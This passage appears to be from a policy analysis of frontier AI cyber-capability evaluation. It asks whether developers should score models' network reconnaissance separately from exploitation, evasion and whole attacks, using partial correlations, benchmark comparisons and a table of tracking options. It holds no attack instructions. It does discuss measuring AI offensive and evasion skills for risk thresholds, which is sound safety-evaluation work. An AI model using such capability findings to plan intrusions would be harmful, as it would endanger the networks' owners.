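A strong correlation between reconnaissance and whole attacks would not settle the matter, because general skill could produce it. The evaluator needs the partial correlation, which is what remains after taking general skill into account. With R for reconnaissance, W for whole attacks and G for general skill:

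partial correlation = (r(RW) − r(RG) × r(WG)) ÷ √((1 − r(RG)²) × (1 − r(WG)²))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that reconnaissance has a correlation of 0.80 with whole attacks and 0.90 with general skill, and that general skill has a correlation of 0.85 with whole attacks. The partial correlation between reconnaissance and whole attacks, controlling for general skill, is then only about 0.15. Reconnaissance would predict whole attacks very well on its own, but it would explain only about 2% of the variation that general skill leaves unexplained.

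Some evidence suggests a strong common factor. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scores rose for network attack simulation, exploitation, long scenarios and open-ended challenges. AISI also found that the length of tasks models can complete is growing at similar rates in cybersecurity and programming. Developers seem to accept the connection. The Frontier Model Forum's list of benchmarks that members cite for cyber risk includes SWE-bench Verified, a general programming test. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all cite it.

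Among models tested at the same time, though, these skills were only weakly correlated. Across the nine models Yang and colleagues tested, the correlation between listing weaknesses and writing working exploits was only about 0.2. In *BountyBench*, the correlation across eight agents between finding flaws and exploiting flaws described to them was about 0.15. If a single common factor strongly affected all these skills, the correlations should have been higher.

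But these samples are too small to show whether the common factor is strong or almost absent. With nine models, an observed correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. With eight agents, 0.15 is compatible with about −0.6 to 0.8.

Evasion is the best evidence that cyber skills don't always improve together. In Irregular's comparison, the average evasion score stayed flat while every other average rose, so anyone relying on a general score would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was better at staying hidden. The two evasion tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved may partly explain the flat score. Still, the published results support a separate evasion score more strongly than a separate reconnaissance score.

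The software around a model can also matter more than the model's general skill. GPT-5's results with ARTEMIS and with CyAgent differed far more on the university network than on *Cybench*. A reconnaissance test of the complete agent might have picked up part of this difference. But the university scores also covered exploitation, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from reconnaissance.

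An evaluator would need many models to settle the question by correlation. Detecting a true partial correlation of 0.6 with 80% probability at the usual significance level would take about 20 models, and detecting one of 0.3 would take about 85. Versions of the same model are not fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher. Giving a weaker agent a stronger agent's map is a more practical experiment, because the weaker agent's general skill stays the same.

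A reconnaissance score would be worth adding only if it gave an earlier or clearer warning than the indicators developers already have. OpenAI's capture-the-flag score had risen sharply to 76% by November 2025. That was about three months before OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, in February 2026, and nine months before it announced in August that it could not rule out Critical. Axios reports that in December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. One company's record over a single year can't show that the capture-the-flag score is a reliable indicator.

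### Four options

| Option | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold | The developer has to act when a model crosses it | Likely to cause many false alarms or give little lead time |
| Reported component score | Creates a record across models at low cost | Means little if the test is too easy |
| Open-ended tests with no planted route | Test the agent's judgement about where to look | Expensive, and failures are hard to interpret |
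| No separate tracking | No extra cost | Nobody can learn whether reconnaissance improved first |

A separate threshold has the weakest support. Listing machines and services would be too low a bar, as it would be for a tripwire. If a developer set the threshold at noticing a weakness that testers hadn't planted in a well-defended network, a model might cross it just as it became able to complete the attack. A useful threshold would have to lie between the two, and the published results don't show where.

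It would also be hard to argue that reconnaissance meets the five criteria OpenAI uses to decide which categories of risk to track. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A map of a network causes no severe harm by itself. People could produce one with the tools of 2021, and defenders can make it less useful by changing the network. OpenAI designed these criteria for whole categories such as cybersecurity, so they don't rule out a reconnaissance test within that category. But they suggest that reconnaissance should be part of the evidence for whether a model has reached a threshold.

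Developers could reasonably choose not to track reconnaissance at all if coding, exploit and long-scenario scores already gave the same warning, as they may well do. But a developer that never records reconnaissance separately can't check this, and adding a score to tests it already runs would take little extra work. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework to better reflect future models and the environments they operate in, so it has an opportunity to add a reconnaissance score.

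The evidence best supports scoring reconnaissance as one component of open-ended tests. In each attempt, testers could record how many hours and tokens the agent took to first recognise the machine or weakness that its successful route depended on. They would also need to report any false findings, the help the agent received and the number of attempts.

Once a later model succeeds, records of earlier failures could help show whether reconnaissance improved first. For example, if AISI has kept the records of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at Zero Energy, it could check whether Sol noticed any of the weaknesses that the Astra models later used. If Sol noticed them but couldn't exploit them, reconnaissance came first, and a good reconnaissance score would have given some warning. If Sol never noticed them, poor reconnaissance was probably part of what stopped it, and the score might have jumped only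 when the whole attack became possible. Different models may take different routes, so the absence of a weakness from one record wouldn't prove much, but AISI could make the comparison without running another attack.

Until evaluators have made such comparisons for several generations of models, a high reconnaissance score should have modest consequences. It could prompt a confidential report to a government institute and more testing of exploitation, evasion and long attacks. The developer would then use the results of those tests to decide whether to pause training or restrict access.
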